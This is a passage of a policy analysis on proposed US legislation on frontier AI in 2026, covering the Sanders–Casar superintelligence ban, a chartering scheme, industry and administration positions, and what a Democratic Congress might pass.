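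ITIF, a technology policy think tank, and Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, both oppose this kind of regulation. ITIF's affiliate, the Center for Data Innovation, objects to fixed compute thresholds. Its objection is stronger for a threshold of 10^25 operations, because Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above that level by mid-2025. Cruz introduced a bill in 2025 that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules that hindered them.

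The companies' leaders want more oversight than President Trump does. Cappelletti says Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman and Musk disagree with him on this, and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett 2026) reported that, on the day the bill came out, tech executives were urging the United Nations to act. None of this is support for a charter. Anthropic's request for a statutory process to block unsafe releases is closest to the Senate talks. OpenAI, whose chief executive asked Congress for licensing in 2023, said in June 2026 that government review of its customers should not become the long-term default. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes earlier pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause if they see a danger, but the companies did not agree to let a Cabinet secretary make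 that decision.

The charter proposals come from the industry's critics and would badly hurt the incumbents. A pause would stop OpenAI's and Anthropic's next models, and separation would break up Google. These alignments fit poorly with the suspicion, common in 2023, that licensing was a way for incumbents to protect themselves. Stigler's theory predicts that established companies will ask for control over entry, but here the demand comes from people who want fewer frontier models from anyone. A new developer would still need the same charter, regardless of who had asked for it.

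### What a Democratic Congress could pass

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in a Republican-controlled Congress, where it was unlikely to pass. Democrats won the midterm elections in November and will take control in January 2027. Wilkins describes the bill as gaining momentum and reports that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is also pushing it. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the agenda "on day one".

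There is little evidence of momentum, though. Representative Ted Lieu of California, a member of the House Democratic leadership, complained after the election that Republicans had let the AI industry "run wild", but that is not an endorsement of this bill. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party divided between compromise with Republicans and sweeping rules. Winning a majority does not end that disagreement and may deepen it, because Democrats must now choose which bills to bring to a vote.

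H.R. 10538 expires with the current Congress at the start of January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Jayapal still has to turn her framework into a bill, with definitions, deadlines and a procedure for appeals. Those provisions will determine whether a qualified start-up would be entitled to a charter.

A bill would then go to the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and then to the President. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and according to Roll Call he also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. He is very unlikely to sign a law that bans superintelligence. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans. A charter law probably won't pass before his term ends in January 2029 without a disaster or a sudden change in his views.

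A compromise like the one in the Senate talks has a better chance of passing. It would give Republicans a single national standard in place of state laws, and Democrats a power to block unsafe models. The Trump administration has already forced two models off the market, so it can hardly object to blocking models in principle. Such a law would leave a new company free to train a frontier model and give the government a say only over its release.

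Even if the new majority passes no bills, its committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and subpoena documents, including the White House's unpublished framework on model releases. Seeing that framework in 2027 might be more useful than any of the bills to a start-up that does not know which models the government wants to review.
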